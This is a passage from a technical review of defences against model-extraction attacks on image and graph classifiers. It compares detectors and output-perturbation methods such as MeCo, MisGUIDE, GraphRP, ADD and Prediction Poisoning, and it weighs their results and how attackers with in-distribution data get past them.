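| FashionMNIST | 34.8% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.9% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

Averaging recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and more than half on MNIST and Flowers-17, but did not help on FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10. An attacker can choose whichever method works better, so the higher of the last two columns is the fairer measure of protection. Most of the protection comes from forcing the models to disagree. With five models trained in the ordinary way and the same selection rule, the CIFAR-10 clone still reached 84.3 per cent accuracy, about a point below the undefended figure.

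At similar accuracy for users, the ensemble protected four of the five datasets better than Adaptive Misinformation did. The largest gap was on MNIST, where the clone reached 51.3 per cent accuracy against the ensemble and 83.5 per cent against Adaptive Misinformation. Adaptive Misinformation did slightly better on Flowers-17, where it held the clone to 27.2 per cent. Its own paper reported a much lower 14.3 per cent, partly because the defence there gave up several points of users' accuracy, which this comparison did not allow. The two experiments also used different borrowed photographs.

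The ensemble also works when the interface returns only hard labels, where it reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 clone from 73.6 to 55.0 per cent. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) points out that defences which alter the probabilities but keep the top class have no effect in this setting.

The results against JBDA are more informative about ID attackers, because its queries are altered ID images. On FashionMNIST, the clone reached 73.3 per cent without the defence and 72.3 per cent with it. On MNIST, the defence lowered the clone's score from 88.5 to 79.0 per cent. Kariyappa and colleagues explain that the ensemble's models may not differ much in their predictions on images this close to the training data. An attacker of the FashionMNIST model who has a few pictures of clothes would therefore choose JBDA over KnockoffNets, and the defence would barely lower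 the clone's score. JBDA was a poor attack on the harder datasets. CIFAR-10 clones reached about 22 per cent with or without the defence, so the results on these datasets don't show how well the defence works against near-ID queries.

### MeCo: perturbing the input before the model answers

Both defences were tested against attackers who borrowed or altered existing images. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) reported that borrowed data works well only if its distribution is close to the victim's training data. It proposed a data-free attack, DFME, which became a standard test for later defences.

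Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, designed a defence called MeCo for such attackers. It has no detector. Before the victim model answers any query $x$, a small network $h$ adds a perturbation to the input that depends on both $x$ and fresh random noise $\epsilon$:

$$D(x)=V\big(x+h(x,\epsilon)\big).$$

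The perturbation is meant to disrupt the training of the generator as well as the clone, because a DFME attacker trains the generator by comparing the losses on nearly identical images. Suppose a step of 0.001 changes the loss by 0.0005, and the defence shifts each of the two losses independently by around 0.01. The noise in the difference is then about 28 times as large as the change the attacker is trying to measure. The attacker would have to average about 800 repetitions just to make the noise as small as that change, in an attack that already takes millions of queries.

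Perturbing every input would normally hurt users too. Wang, Shen and colleagues limit the damage by training $V$ and $h$ together, with a method called distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training distribution $P_0$. Here, training minimises the loss on the worst distribution $P'$ that is still close to $P_0$:

$$\min_{V,\,h}\;\;\sup_{P':\;\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,P_0)\,\le\, b}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P'}\;\mathcal{L}\Big(V\big(x+h(x,\epsilon)\big),\,y\Big).$$

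The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and $b$ limits that distance. The algorithm takes a batch of training images and shifts them slightly in a direction that raises the loss, with a repelling term to stop them from all becoming alike. It then adds the perturbation and updates both networks. A further constraint keeps the answers on these images close with and without the perturbation.

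The constraint applies only near the training data. Elsewhere a perturbation can change the answer completely, so MeCo treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently without ever classifying a query as either. An ID query receives the model's original answer with a small random change. On CIFAR-10, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.099 on average, and users' accuracy fell from 94.9 to 94.2 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the sum averaged 0.312 and accuracy fell from 76.7 to 75.4 per cent.

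Against DFME with soft labels, MeCo reduced the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 clone from 87.4 to 51.7 per cent. A DenseNet clone dropped only from 73.9 to 61.4 per cent, so the attacker could partly make up for the defence by switching to that architecture. On CIFAR-100, MeCo reduced the accuracy of the best clone from 58.7 to 29.6 per cent. Randomly perturbing the output probabilities by a total of 1.0 left the CIFAR-10 clone at 84.3 per cent, which fits the mathematical result that unstructured noise mostly averages out.

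MeCo was considerably less effective when the attacker used hard labels. A data-free attack designed for hard labels produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 84.7 per cent accuracy against the undefended model and 76.9 per cent against MeCo. Perturbations that change the probabilities but not the top class do not affect this attacker.

Wang, Shen and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it. In one test, the attacker added random perturbations to the queries and tried to learn the defence's perturbation network. The clone's accuracy fell to 25.8 per cent. In another, the DFME attacker discarded the probabilities and kept only the top class, which gave 41.2 per cent. Both adaptations did worse than the plain attack's 51.7 per cent, so a sensible attacker would not use them, and the tests are weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against a well-designed adaptation.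 An obvious alternative is to repeat each query and average the answers. This would remove the randomness but take many more queries, and the average answer to an OOD query could still differ from the one the model would give without the defence.

MeCo also lowered clone accuracy against KnockoffNets and JBDA, but Wang, Shen and colleagues report that it becomes less effective as queries get closer to the training data, because its perturbations have less effect on those queries. They had criticised Adaptive Misinformation and the diverse ensemble for requiring knowledge of the attacker's distribution. MeCo doesn't need that knowledge, but its protection still depends on the attacker's queries being unlike the users'.

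Data-free attacks have improved since these tests. In the older attacks, the clone's accuracy rises and falls during training, and an attacker without ID images can't tell when to stop. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* presents an attack that reduces these swings and reports higher clone accuracy than the previous best method on four image datasets. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) have since proposed another form of defensive training against the same kind of attacker, in *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction*. Cheng and colleagues include MeCo in a comparison covered later.

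### MisGUIDE: a separate detector and random answers

Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, returned to explicit detection, with a stronger detector than the victim model's own confidence. They took a Vision Transformer, an image network already trained on a very large photograph collection, and trained it further on the victim model's data. The network turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers. For every class $c$, the defence stores the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of these lists. It then scores a query with list $z$ by its distance to the nearest class:

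$$\text{distance}(z)=\min_c\;(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for less in directions where the class varies a lot. If dog photographs differ widely in background but little in ear shape, odd ears add much more to the distance than an odd background does. A query beyond a set distance counts as OOD. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, a random unfamiliar image scored higher than a random familiar one about 98 per cent of the time.

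The defence returns the model's unaltered answer unless it classifies the query as out-of-distribution (OOD), in which case it returns a random answer with probability $p$. Gurve and colleagues chose $p=0.7$ as the best compromise. Their pseudocode decides whether to randomise by drawing a number from a normal distribution, which would randomise 76 per cent of answers to OOD queries at $p=0.7$ and half of them at $p=0$. They write that $p=0$ leaves every answer unaltered, so they probably meant a uniform distribution.

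The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 against two data-free attacks, DFME and the newer DisGUIDE. DisGUIDE trains a generator to produce images on which the attacker's clones disagree.

| Attack or measure | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone accuracy, DFME, soft labels | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| Clone accuracy, DisGUIDE, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
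| Clone accuracy, DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Victim accuracy | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Without a defence, DisGUIDE produced clones within about a point of the victim model's accuracy, using no real photographs. Both defences brought clone accuracy much closer to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. Adaptive Misinformation reduced clone accuracy more, but also lowered accuracy for users by 18 points, far more than in its own paper. The table shows this defence at only one threshold, and a lower threshold would have helped both users and the attacker. The comparison therefore does not establish which defence limits clone accuracy more for the same loss of accuracy to users.

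MisGUIDE lowers accuracy for users by 3.7 points, which gives a rough idea of how often its detector mistakes users for attackers. When the detector flags a user's image as OOD, MisGUIDE replaces the model's answer with a random one 70 per cent of the time, and a random answer is right one time in ten. If the flagged images are as easy to classify as the others, the detector must flag about 6 per cent of users' images to produce this loss, a rate of false alarms that paying customers could notice.

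Attackers can also use repeated queries to recover the model's real prediction from random answers, but not from Adaptive Misinformation's consistent false answers. If the interface returns hard labels and makes a new random draw each time, an attacker can repeat an OOD query and keep the most frequent answer. The interface returns the model's real prediction about 37 per cent of the time and each of the nine other classes about 7 per cent, so 20 repetitions would usually be enough, unless the provider stores and reuses its answers. A detector that examines an account's queries together, such as *D-ADD*, covered in the next section, might also detect the repetition.

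### Model reprogramming for graph networks

The out-of-distribution (OOD) assumption is still in use. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, presented in August 2026) assumes that attack queries are likely to be OOD and that the defender can prepare with an auxiliary OOD dataset. Its defence, GraphRP, protects graph neural networks, which take networks of connected points as input. For example, the input might be a molecule, with atoms as the points and chemical bonds as the connections, and the model might predict whether the molecule causes genetic mutations.

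GraphRP leaves the victim model's weights unchanged and adds a learned vector to the values that each layer computes. Developers normally use this technique, called model reprogramming, to adapt a trained model to a new task, but Wen and colleagues use it to spoil the answers to unusual graphs. A gate between 0 and 1 scales the added vector.

To set the gate, the defence summarises the structure of each graph in a short list of numbers. These describe how many connections the points have, how often a point's neighbours are connected to each other, and the graph's spectrum, a set of numbers computed from its whole pattern of connections. The defence stores five typical lists, or prototypes, from the training data. If $d$ is the squared distance from a query $G$ to the nearest prototype, the gate is

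$$\alpha(G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,(d-\tau)}}.$$

A graph whose distance is 0.3 above the threshold $\tau$ gets 95 per cent of the added vector, and one 0.3 below gets 5 per cent. Training adjusts the vectors and the threshold so that answers stay correct on in-distribution graphs and differ by at least a set amount from the unmodified answers on the auxiliary out-of-distribution graphs.

Because this gate changes gradually, the answer to an ID query is close to the model's original answer but not identical to it. On the four smaller datasets for which Wen and colleagues report the change, the absolute differences in the probabilities summed to 0.06 to 0.24 on average. Their trade-off analysis of NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, puts the loss to users at less than 2 per cent, but in their accuracy figures for that dataset, accuracy falls from 84.5 to 81.6 per cent.

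On MUTAG, a small set of molecules, a KnockoffNets attacker with soft labels built a clone with 76.5 per cent accuracy when the model had no defence, 60.3 per cent under GraphRP, 71.2 per cent under MeCo and 72.2 per cent under Adaptive Misinformation. Other clone architectures did better, and the strongest reached 78.2 per cent against GraphRP, down from 93.4 per cent without a defence. On NCI1, more queries steadily improved the clone of the undefended model, while the clone of the defended model stayed at about 55 per cent, as one would expect from a distortion that is the same each time.

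Wen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much worse the clone must be than the victim model on users' graphs. Write $g(G)$ for the approximate distortion that the defence adds to the answer for $G$, and $M$ for the largest possible loss. The total variation distance TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Under their assumptions, which include a clone that matches the defended model perfectly on the attacker's queries,

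$$\text{clone's loss}-\text{victim's loss}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,[g(G)]-2M\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{ID},\text{OOD}).$$

This bound gives less assurance than the experiments do. If the attacker's graphs have nothing in common with the users', TV is 1 and the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the case for which the defence was built. Nor can greater overlap produce a large guarantee. Since $g$ lies between 0 and $M$ under the same assumptions, its average over the attacker's graphs can exceed its average over users' graphs by at most $M\,\mathrm{TV}$. The right-hand side is therefore never more than

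$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\,[g(G)]-M\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{ID},\text{OOD}).$$

The theorem cannot promise more harm to the clone than the average distortion in users' own answers.

Two attackers in the experiments try to get past the gate. One trains a generator to imitate the structure of ordinary graphs, but this raises the MUTAG clone's accuracy only from 60.3 to 61.5 per cent. Wen and colleagues argue that the spectrum is hard to forge without access to the training data. The other attacker mixes 10 per cent private ID data into the queries, which raises the clone's accuracy to 63.6 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for the same attack on the undefended model. Most of this attacker's queries are still OOD. The gate would stay mostly closed for a chemist who queried the model with a large collection of real compounds like the users'.

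## Experiments that test whether attackers' queries differ from users' queries

GraphRP evaluates each graph by how closely it resembles the users' graphs, whereas PRADA, which Juuti and co-workers published in 2019, uses the distances between one client's successive queries. PRADA calculates the Shapiro–Wilk score of these distances, a statistic between 0 and 1 that measures how closely a set of numbers follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. An ordinary client's distances should follow it closely, so PRADA raises an alarm when a client's score falls below a threshold.

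This test suits attacks such as JBDA, which start with a few ID images and repeatedly alter them. An altered photograph lies close to its original, while unrelated photographs lie far apart, so the distances form two clusters instead of a single bell curve. An attacker who sends unaltered photographs from an existing dataset doesn't produce this pattern. *D-ADD* tested PRADA against such an attacker, who sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. At a threshold that passed 95 per cent of honest queries, PRADA also passed 95.5 per cent of the attacker's queries, so it did no better than flagging queries at random.

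### Judging each query by its content

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, built a detector for attackers who query with borrowed photographs, then considered how well it would work against attackers with better data. They trained five victim models, each starting from a 34-layer image network pre-trained on ImageNet. The models recognised 256 kinds of object (Caltech), 200 species of bird (CUBS), five classes of retina image used to diagnose diabetic eye disease (Diabetic5), 43 traffic signs (GTSRB) and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A KnockoffNets attacker sent each model 100,000 ImageNet photographs, received the full probabilities, and trained a clone that started from the same pre-trained network.

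The detector is a separate classifier in front of the victim model. Atli and colleagues took a larger network, also trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer to separate the victim model's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested it with 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as the hostile queries. If the detector flags a query, the service shuffles the probabilities among the classes before returning them.

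| Victim model | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy, no defence | Hostile queries caught | Honest queries passed | Clone accuracy if all hostile queries get shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 56% | 29.6% |
| CUBS | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 93% | 20.1% |
| Diabetic5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 99% | 28.0% |
| GTSRB | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 99% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 96% | 2.9% |

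The detector did best when users' queries were retina images or traffic signs, which look nothing like the ImageNet photographs the attacker sent. It did worst on Caltech, which shares 42 per cent of its labels with ImageNet, catching 63 per cent of the attacker's queries and wrongly flagging 44 per cent of users' queries. At the same rate of false alarms, two of three existing methods for detecting out-of-distribution images did better, catching 87 and 88 per cent of the attacker's queries. But when Atli and colleagues set the three methods to let 95 per cent of users' Caltech queries pass, none caught more than 13 per cent of the attacker's. The new detector's results hardly changed when the attacker's photographs came from OpenImages instead, so it had not just learned to recognise ImageNet photographs.

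The last column of the table assumes that the detector catches every hostile query, which is far from true for Caltech. Even under that assumption, the Caltech clone's accuracy of 29.6 per cent is well above the 0.4 per cent expected from guessing among 256 classes. The CIFAR-10 clone's 2.9 per cent is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A clone that scores so far below chance has learned which class to avoid, so the shuffled answers still carried some information about the true ones.

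An attacker has some reason to choose photographs close to the victim model's task, and the detector is weakest on those photographs. When Atli and colleagues used retina images to attack the other four models, the clones reached only 3.9 to 41.9 per cent accuracy. But the photographs don't have to be close to the task. ImageNet has no traffic-sign classes in common with GTSRB, yet it still produced a clone with 94.8 per cent accuracy. That result depended partly on how the victim model was trained. When the traffic-sign model was a five-layer network trained from scratch, with 91.5 per cent accuracy, the clone reached only 54.5 per cent.

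Atli and colleagues argued that an attack with in-distribution (ID) data would defeat their detector, though they did not run one. A realistic attacker who knows the task can collect suitable images, because search engines, public datasets and data vendors can supply unlabelled data for almost any domain. Atli and colleagues wrote that, in the worst case, the share of honest queries that pass would drop to 50 per cent, and they considered this limitation inherent in every method that looks for out-of-distribution inputs.

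If attackers and users draw their queries from the same distribution, any rule that judges queries one at a time flags the same share of both. The detector's threshold determines whether that share is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, so a provider can't flag more of an attacker's queries without also flagging the same share of users' queries. Examining a client's queries together doesn't help either if the whole sequence resembles a user's. For some functions, attackers can use covert learning to make purposeful queries look random.

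### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means in practice

Even the results on retina images and traffic signs look less impressive when hostile queries are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries, 100 of them hostile, and its detector catches 99 per cent of hostile queries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It flags 99 hostile queries and 999 honest ones, so only 9 per cent of the flagged queries are hostile. One hostile query in a thousand is plausible for a busy service, since it is the proportion that an attack of 50,000 queries would produce in a month with 50 million queries.

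With the rates for CIFAR-10 in the table, 4 per cent of users' queries would trigger an alarm, and about 2 per cent of the flagged queries would come from attackers. The harm to users depends on how the service responds. If it returns a false answer to each flagged query, users get false answers to 4 per cent of their queries. If it closes the account behind each flagged query, it will close far more users' accounts than attackers' accounts, because the false alarms are spread across many customers while the attackers' queries may all come from one account.

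A provider can reduce these errors by waiting for several alarms from the same account before acting. At the 99 and 1 per cent rates, a customer who sends 1,000 dog photographs triggers about ten alarms, and an attacker who sends 1,000 cat photographs triggers about 990. A threshold of 100 alarms would easily separate the two if false alarms were spread evenly across honest customers, but they may not be. An animal shelter that photographs every dog through the bars of a dim kennel could trigger hundreds.

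### Judging an account's queries together

Two later detectors score each query in better ways. SAME reconstructs the query and uses a poor reconstruction as a sign of an attack. FDINet measures how far the query's features (the numbers the victim model computes inside its layers) deviate from those of the victim model's training data.

Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy (ADD), the detector in *D-ADD*, instead compares an account's recent queries as a group with the training data. Like MisGUIDE, it stores the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of the training images' features for each class $c$. It treats each class's features as a multivariate Gaussian. It also keeps a window of features from each account's last $N$ queries, where $N$ is usually 16 or 32. ADD initially fills this window with training images so that a new customer does not immediately trigger an alarm.

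When a query arrives, ADD sorts the window by the class that the victim model predicts. For the $n_c$ queries that the model assigns to class $c$, it calculates their mean $m_c$ and covariance matrix $S_c$. It then measures the distance between the two Gaussian distributions:

$$d_c=\lVert \mu_c-m_c\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big[\Sigma_c+S_c-2\big(\Sigma_c S_c\big)^{1/2}\Big],\qquad \text{score}=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,d_c.$$

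The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, $d_c$ is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the training beagles have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on some feature, and an attacker sends cats that the model calls beagles and that have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 on it. One cat at that mean would not look unusual, because about a third of the training beagles lie at least as far from their own mean. As a group, however, the cats have a distance of $1^2+0.8^2=1.64$, while an honest customer's beagles with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.9 have a distance of 0.02.

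If the score exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label; otherwise it returns the model's unaltered answer. The weights $n_c/N$ help honest customers who send images from only a few classes, such as a beagle breeder, because the score ignores classes that do not appear in the window. A further step moves each query's features part of the way towards the centres of the classes to which the model gives a high probability. This brings blurred or oddly lit dogs closer to the training data, while most OOD images barely move because the model gives no class a clearly higher probability than the others.

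The next table shows the share of hostile queries that pass when the threshold lets 95 per cent of honest queries through. "Top probability" treats the victim model's low confidence in its answer as suspicious, as Adaptive Misinformation does. In the last row, the honest customers' photographs come from STL-10, a separate collection that shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

| Victim model and honest queries | Hostile queries | Top probability | PRADA | ADD |
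|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothes | 5.3% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 90.6% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 95.5% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 70.2% | 4.8% |
| Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 51.2% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, honest queries from STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 49.2% | 5.7% |

ADD was the best detector in every one of these comparisons, and by far the best in all but one. The last row is probably the closest to real use, because customers rarely send images from exactly the training distribution. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest queries would still be too strict for most services. If one query in a thousand is hostile, at least 98 per cent of the alarms at that threshold are false, even if the detector catches every hostile query.

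The full defence therefore uses a much more lenient threshold, which reduces accuracy on ID images by almost nothing. It still reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 clone from 87.1 to 12.4 per cent for KnockoffNets, and from 91.1 to 10.5 per cent for the data-free attack DFME. It worked equally well when the service returned only hard labels. *D-ADD* reports that users lose less than 0.1 per cent in accuracy, but in its own results accuracy fell further on two datasets, from 99.3 to 99.0 per cent on MNIST and from 74.5 to 74.2 per cent on CIFAR-100.

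The comparison with older defences is less reliable. On all five datasets, its clone accuracies for the diverse ensemble match those Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021. The clone of the undefended Flowers-17 model reached 69.9 per cent accuracy in the 2021 experiments and 82.4 per cent in the newer ones, so the attacks were not equally strong and the size of ADD's lead is uncertain.

ADD needs a weaker OOD assumption than Atli and colleagues' detector. Single queries may look ordinary, but an attacker's queries must be less similar to the training data overall than a user's queries are. *D-ADD* tests this with an adaptive attacker who has some ID images and spreads them evenly among the borrowed ones. With 5,000 ID images, the attacker's clone reached 89.4 per cent accuracy when the CIFAR-10 model was undefended and 27.5 per cent when it was defended. A clone trained on the 5,000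 ID images alone reached 70.5 per cent.

*D-ADD* counts this as a success because the borrowed photographs no longer help the attacker. An attacker who understood the defence would leave them out, send only queries that resemble a user's, and get 70.5 per cent rather than 27.5. Real images can also help an attacker more than a far larger number of borrowed ones. Against the FashionMNIST model without a defence, 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits produced a clone with 48.7 per cent accuracy, while 600 pictures of clothes produced one with 73.9 per cent.

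The attacker can also divide the queries among many accounts, as companies have reported. *D-ADD* estimates that this would take thousands of accounts, because the detector needs only a short window of queries from each. Atli and colleagues doubted that any method relying on a client's history would detect such attacks, and research from June 2026 also found that they can escape detection. Atli and colleagues noted that charging every customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries would make the extra accounts too expensive, but would also exclude customers who can't afford the fee.

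### How much in-distribution data helps the attacker

*D-ADD* leaves out attackers with plenty of ID data, on the grounds that they could train a comparable model without extracting one. Shafran and colleagues examined this question from the attacker's side. Papers on extraction commonly claim or presume that it saves the attacker from having to collect and label data. If the attack works only with ID data, the attacker still has to collect the data and avoids only the labelling.

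Shafran and colleagues varied the share of in-distribution (ID) data among the attacker's queries and found that access to ID data mattered more than the attack policy, the method an attacker uses to choose queries. Clones reached nearly the same accuracy whether they learned from the victim model's soft labels, its hard labels or the dataset's true labels. Soft labels improved accuracy by only about 4 per cent. For an attacker with ID data, the victim model is therefore roughly equivalent to a human labeller.

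Atli and colleagues used borrowed photographs and found a much larger benefit from soft labels. When the service returned hard labels instead of probabilities, the Caltech clone's accuracy fell from 68.5 to 41.9 per cent, and the bird clone's from 54.8 to 18.0 per cent. The two results are compatible because the value of the probabilities depends on the picture. If the bird classifier receives a picture of a kitchen, the top class is almost arbitrary, but the probabilities for all 200 species show how the model responds to the picture's shapes and colours. For a picture of a sparrow, the top class provides most of the information needed to train the clone. Hiding the probabilities therefore probably hinders attackers with OOD queries much more than those with ID queries.

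Attacks are also hard to compare because OOD queries can be useful. An attack may succeed because its policy picks good queries, or because the victim model's answers to unrelated images reveal a lot about the model's task. Shafran and colleagues therefore built a benchmark where they could control how informative the victim model's answers to OOD queries were. If those answers reveal little, an attack can't score well just by sending unrelated images, so its policy has to find useful queries. The control lowers the victim model's accuracy, and they do not propose it as a defence.

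Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, compared sources of data directly. They trained three CIFAR-10 victim models and attacked each in 180 configurations, using between 1,000 and 45,000 queries and receiving only hard labels. The attacker had one of three sets of images: CIFAR-10 itself, which was the victim models' training data; CINIC-10, a separate and harder dataset of the same ten classes; or images from Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text. The following table shows clone accuracy for the most accurate victim model, which scored 97.1 per cent. The clone was an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet.

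| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.6% | 73.2% | 66.8% |
| 5,000 | 88.7% | 83.8% | 72.0% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 86.1% | 70.5% |
| 20,000 | 93.9% | 89.0% | 69.0% |
| 45,000 | 95.4% | 91.4% | 73.8% |

The source of the images mattered more than their number, in line with Shafran and colleagues' result. A thousand CIFAR-10 images produced a better clone than 45,000 generated ones. The first column somewhat overstates what an ID attacker can achieve. It uses the victim model's training images, which attackers rarely have and on which the model's answers are unusually accurate. New photographs from the same distribution would probably give results between the first two columns.

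The second column suggests a problem for detectors that judge queries by their similarity to the training data. CINIC-10 resembles CIFAR-10 in much the same way as STL-10 does, since both contain photographs of the same kinds of object from other collections, and *D-ADD* used STL-10 to represent honest customers. A detector lenient enough to accept those customers would probably also accept an attacker with CINIC-10 images, who needs only 10,000 of them to train a clone with 86 per cent accuracy.

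The choice of starting network also affects how much an attacker gains from a small set of ID images. A small clone that Oliynyk and colleagues trained from scratch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached about 72 per cent accuracy, close to the 70.5 per cent that *D-ADD* reports for an attacker with the same number of images. Starting from ImageNet weights raised this to about 89 per cent, as good as the result in *D-ADD* for an attacker who copied an undefended model using 5,000 ID images and ten times as many borrowed ones. Attackers can download such weights for free, so forcing them to rely on a few thousand ID images may protect a model much less than *D-ADD*'s test suggests.

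Generated images weaken the argument that data-free attacks cost too much. With 45,000 queries instead of the 20 million in Shafran and colleagues' calculation, an attacker can pay about five cents per query before commercial labelling becomes cheaper. The clones in this experiment reached 74 to 79 per cent accuracy across the three victim models, well below a model trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images, but the attacker needs only the names of the ten classes and no photographs.

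Such an attacker would also have trouble judging how accurate the clone is. The clones in the table scored between 96 and 98 per cent on held-out generated images, but their real accuracy was between 67 and 74 per cent. For clones trained on CINIC-10, the attacker's own test underestimated accuracy. With 45,000 queries, accuracy was 77.5 per cent on that test and 91.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. Even a few hundred labelled ID images would therefore be useful to an attacker as a test set.

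Oliynyk and colleagues also reviewed 44 papers on attacks against image classifiers. In 33 per cent of them, the attacker had at least some of the victim model's original data, and in 18 per cent the attacker had similar images from another source. Attackers used unrelated images in 49 per cent and artificial images in 27 per cent, with some papers in more than one group. The 33 per cent figure overstates how common ID queries are, because a paper counted even if less than 5 per cent of the attacker's data was original. Still, the review contradicts Kariyappa and Qureshi's claim that all existing attacks send OOD queries. It also shows that researchers have rarely studied attackers with similar images, although Oliynyk and colleagues consider such images easy to collect and these attacks potentially the most threatening.

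### Whether such an attacker saves only the cost of labels

If an attacker with enough in-distribution data gains only cheap labels from the victim model, a provider might decide that this attacker is not worth stopping. Results on CIFAR-10 support that view, because clones trained on true labels and clones trained on the victim model's labels are about equally accurate, and human labels cost about four cents an image.

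In other fields, labels may be the most expensive part of the dataset. Suppose, using invented prices, that a hospital contractor has 10,000 unlabelled retina images, and that a specialist charges \$2 to grade each one while a commercial model charges one cent. Extraction would then reduce the cost of labelling from \$20,000 to \$100. An attacker who "only" saves on labels would still get most of what the commercial model's owner paid for.

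The victim model may also give better labels than the attacker could buy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) tests for this benefit by attacking a model trained on a billion private images. The attacker queried it with either 10 per cent or all of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs, ignoring their labels. The attack counted as a success only if the clone outperformed a model trained on the same photographs with ImageNet's labels. A clone that passes this test has gained something from the private images that the attacker couldn't have obtained by paying people to label ImageNet. Comparisons on CIFAR-10 can't reveal such a gain if the victim model learned from the same labels that the attacker would otherwise use.

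An attacker who wants the clone for reconnaissance has another reason to query the victim model, because human labels do not show which inputs the model gets wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues found these mistakes hard to copy. Even with 45,000 of the victim model's training images and the same architecture, their clones reproduced 95 to 98 per cent of its correct predictions on test images but only 21 to 51 per cent of its incorrect ones.

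The choice of images may explain part of this gap, since a model makes few mistakes on its own training images and an attacker who uses them sees few mistakes to copy. The results for the 18-layer clones fit this explanation. They imply that clones trained on CIFAR-10 images reproduced 23, 30 and 44 per cent of the three victim models' mistakes, while those trained on CINIC-10 reproduced 43, 43 and 47 per cent. The CINIC-10 clones were less accurate, so some of the extra matches may be coincidence. But if the explanation is right, new photographs of the same kinds of object are more useful for reconnaissance than the victim model's own training data.

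## Experiments on defences that do not depend on spotting unusual inputs

An attacker whose photographs pass for users' photographs can get past any detector that judges inputs, so some defences don't try to tell unusual queries from ordinary ones. Several of them rely instead on the fact that a user reads an answer, while an attacker trains a model on it.

### Altering probabilities to misdirect the clone's training

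Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, designed a defence around this difference. A clone learns in small steps, each of which shifts its parameters. For a given query, let $g_k$ be the direction in which the parameters must move to make class $k$ more probable. If the service returns the probabilities $y$, the clone's training step is

$$u(y)=\sum_k y_k\,g_k .$$

An answer of 0.70 beagle and 0.25 basset hound pushes the clone mostly towards beagle and a little towards basset hound. The defence returns altered probabilities $\tilde y$, chosen so that the resulting step points as far as possible away from the true one:

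$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\left\lVert \frac{u(\tilde y)}{\lVert u(\tilde y)\rVert}-\frac{u(y)}{\lVert u(y)\rVert}\right\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k|\tilde y_k-y_k|\le\varepsilon .$$

This expression grows with the angle between the two steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The provider doesn't have the clone, so it computes the directions $g_k$ on a stand-in network, and an untrained one with random weights worked best. The defence tries putting all the probability on each class in turn, picks the class that turns the step furthest, and mixes that answer into the model's original prediction as far as the budget allows.

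Orekondy and colleagues attacked six image classifiers with 50,000 queries per attack. On MNIST, the defence lowered accuracy for users by less than a percentage point and lowered the KnockoffNets clone's accuracy from 99.1 to 69.8 per cent. On the bird dataset, it lowered accuracy for users by 2 points and the clone's accuracy from 65.1 to 41.9 per cent. The KnockoffNets attacker sent images from an independent collection. The other three attackers altered between 100 and 1,000 starting images, typically from the users' distribution. None of the four had a large set of in-distribution (ID) images.

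Even with access to the clone's exact parameters, the defence turned the clone's training steps by only 25 degrees on average at a budget of about 1. A step turned by that much still moves about 90 per cent as far in the right direction as an unaltered step of the same length. Training made the clone worse only at a budget of 2, where the average turn exceeded 90 degrees, but a budget that large allows the defence to return any answer at all.

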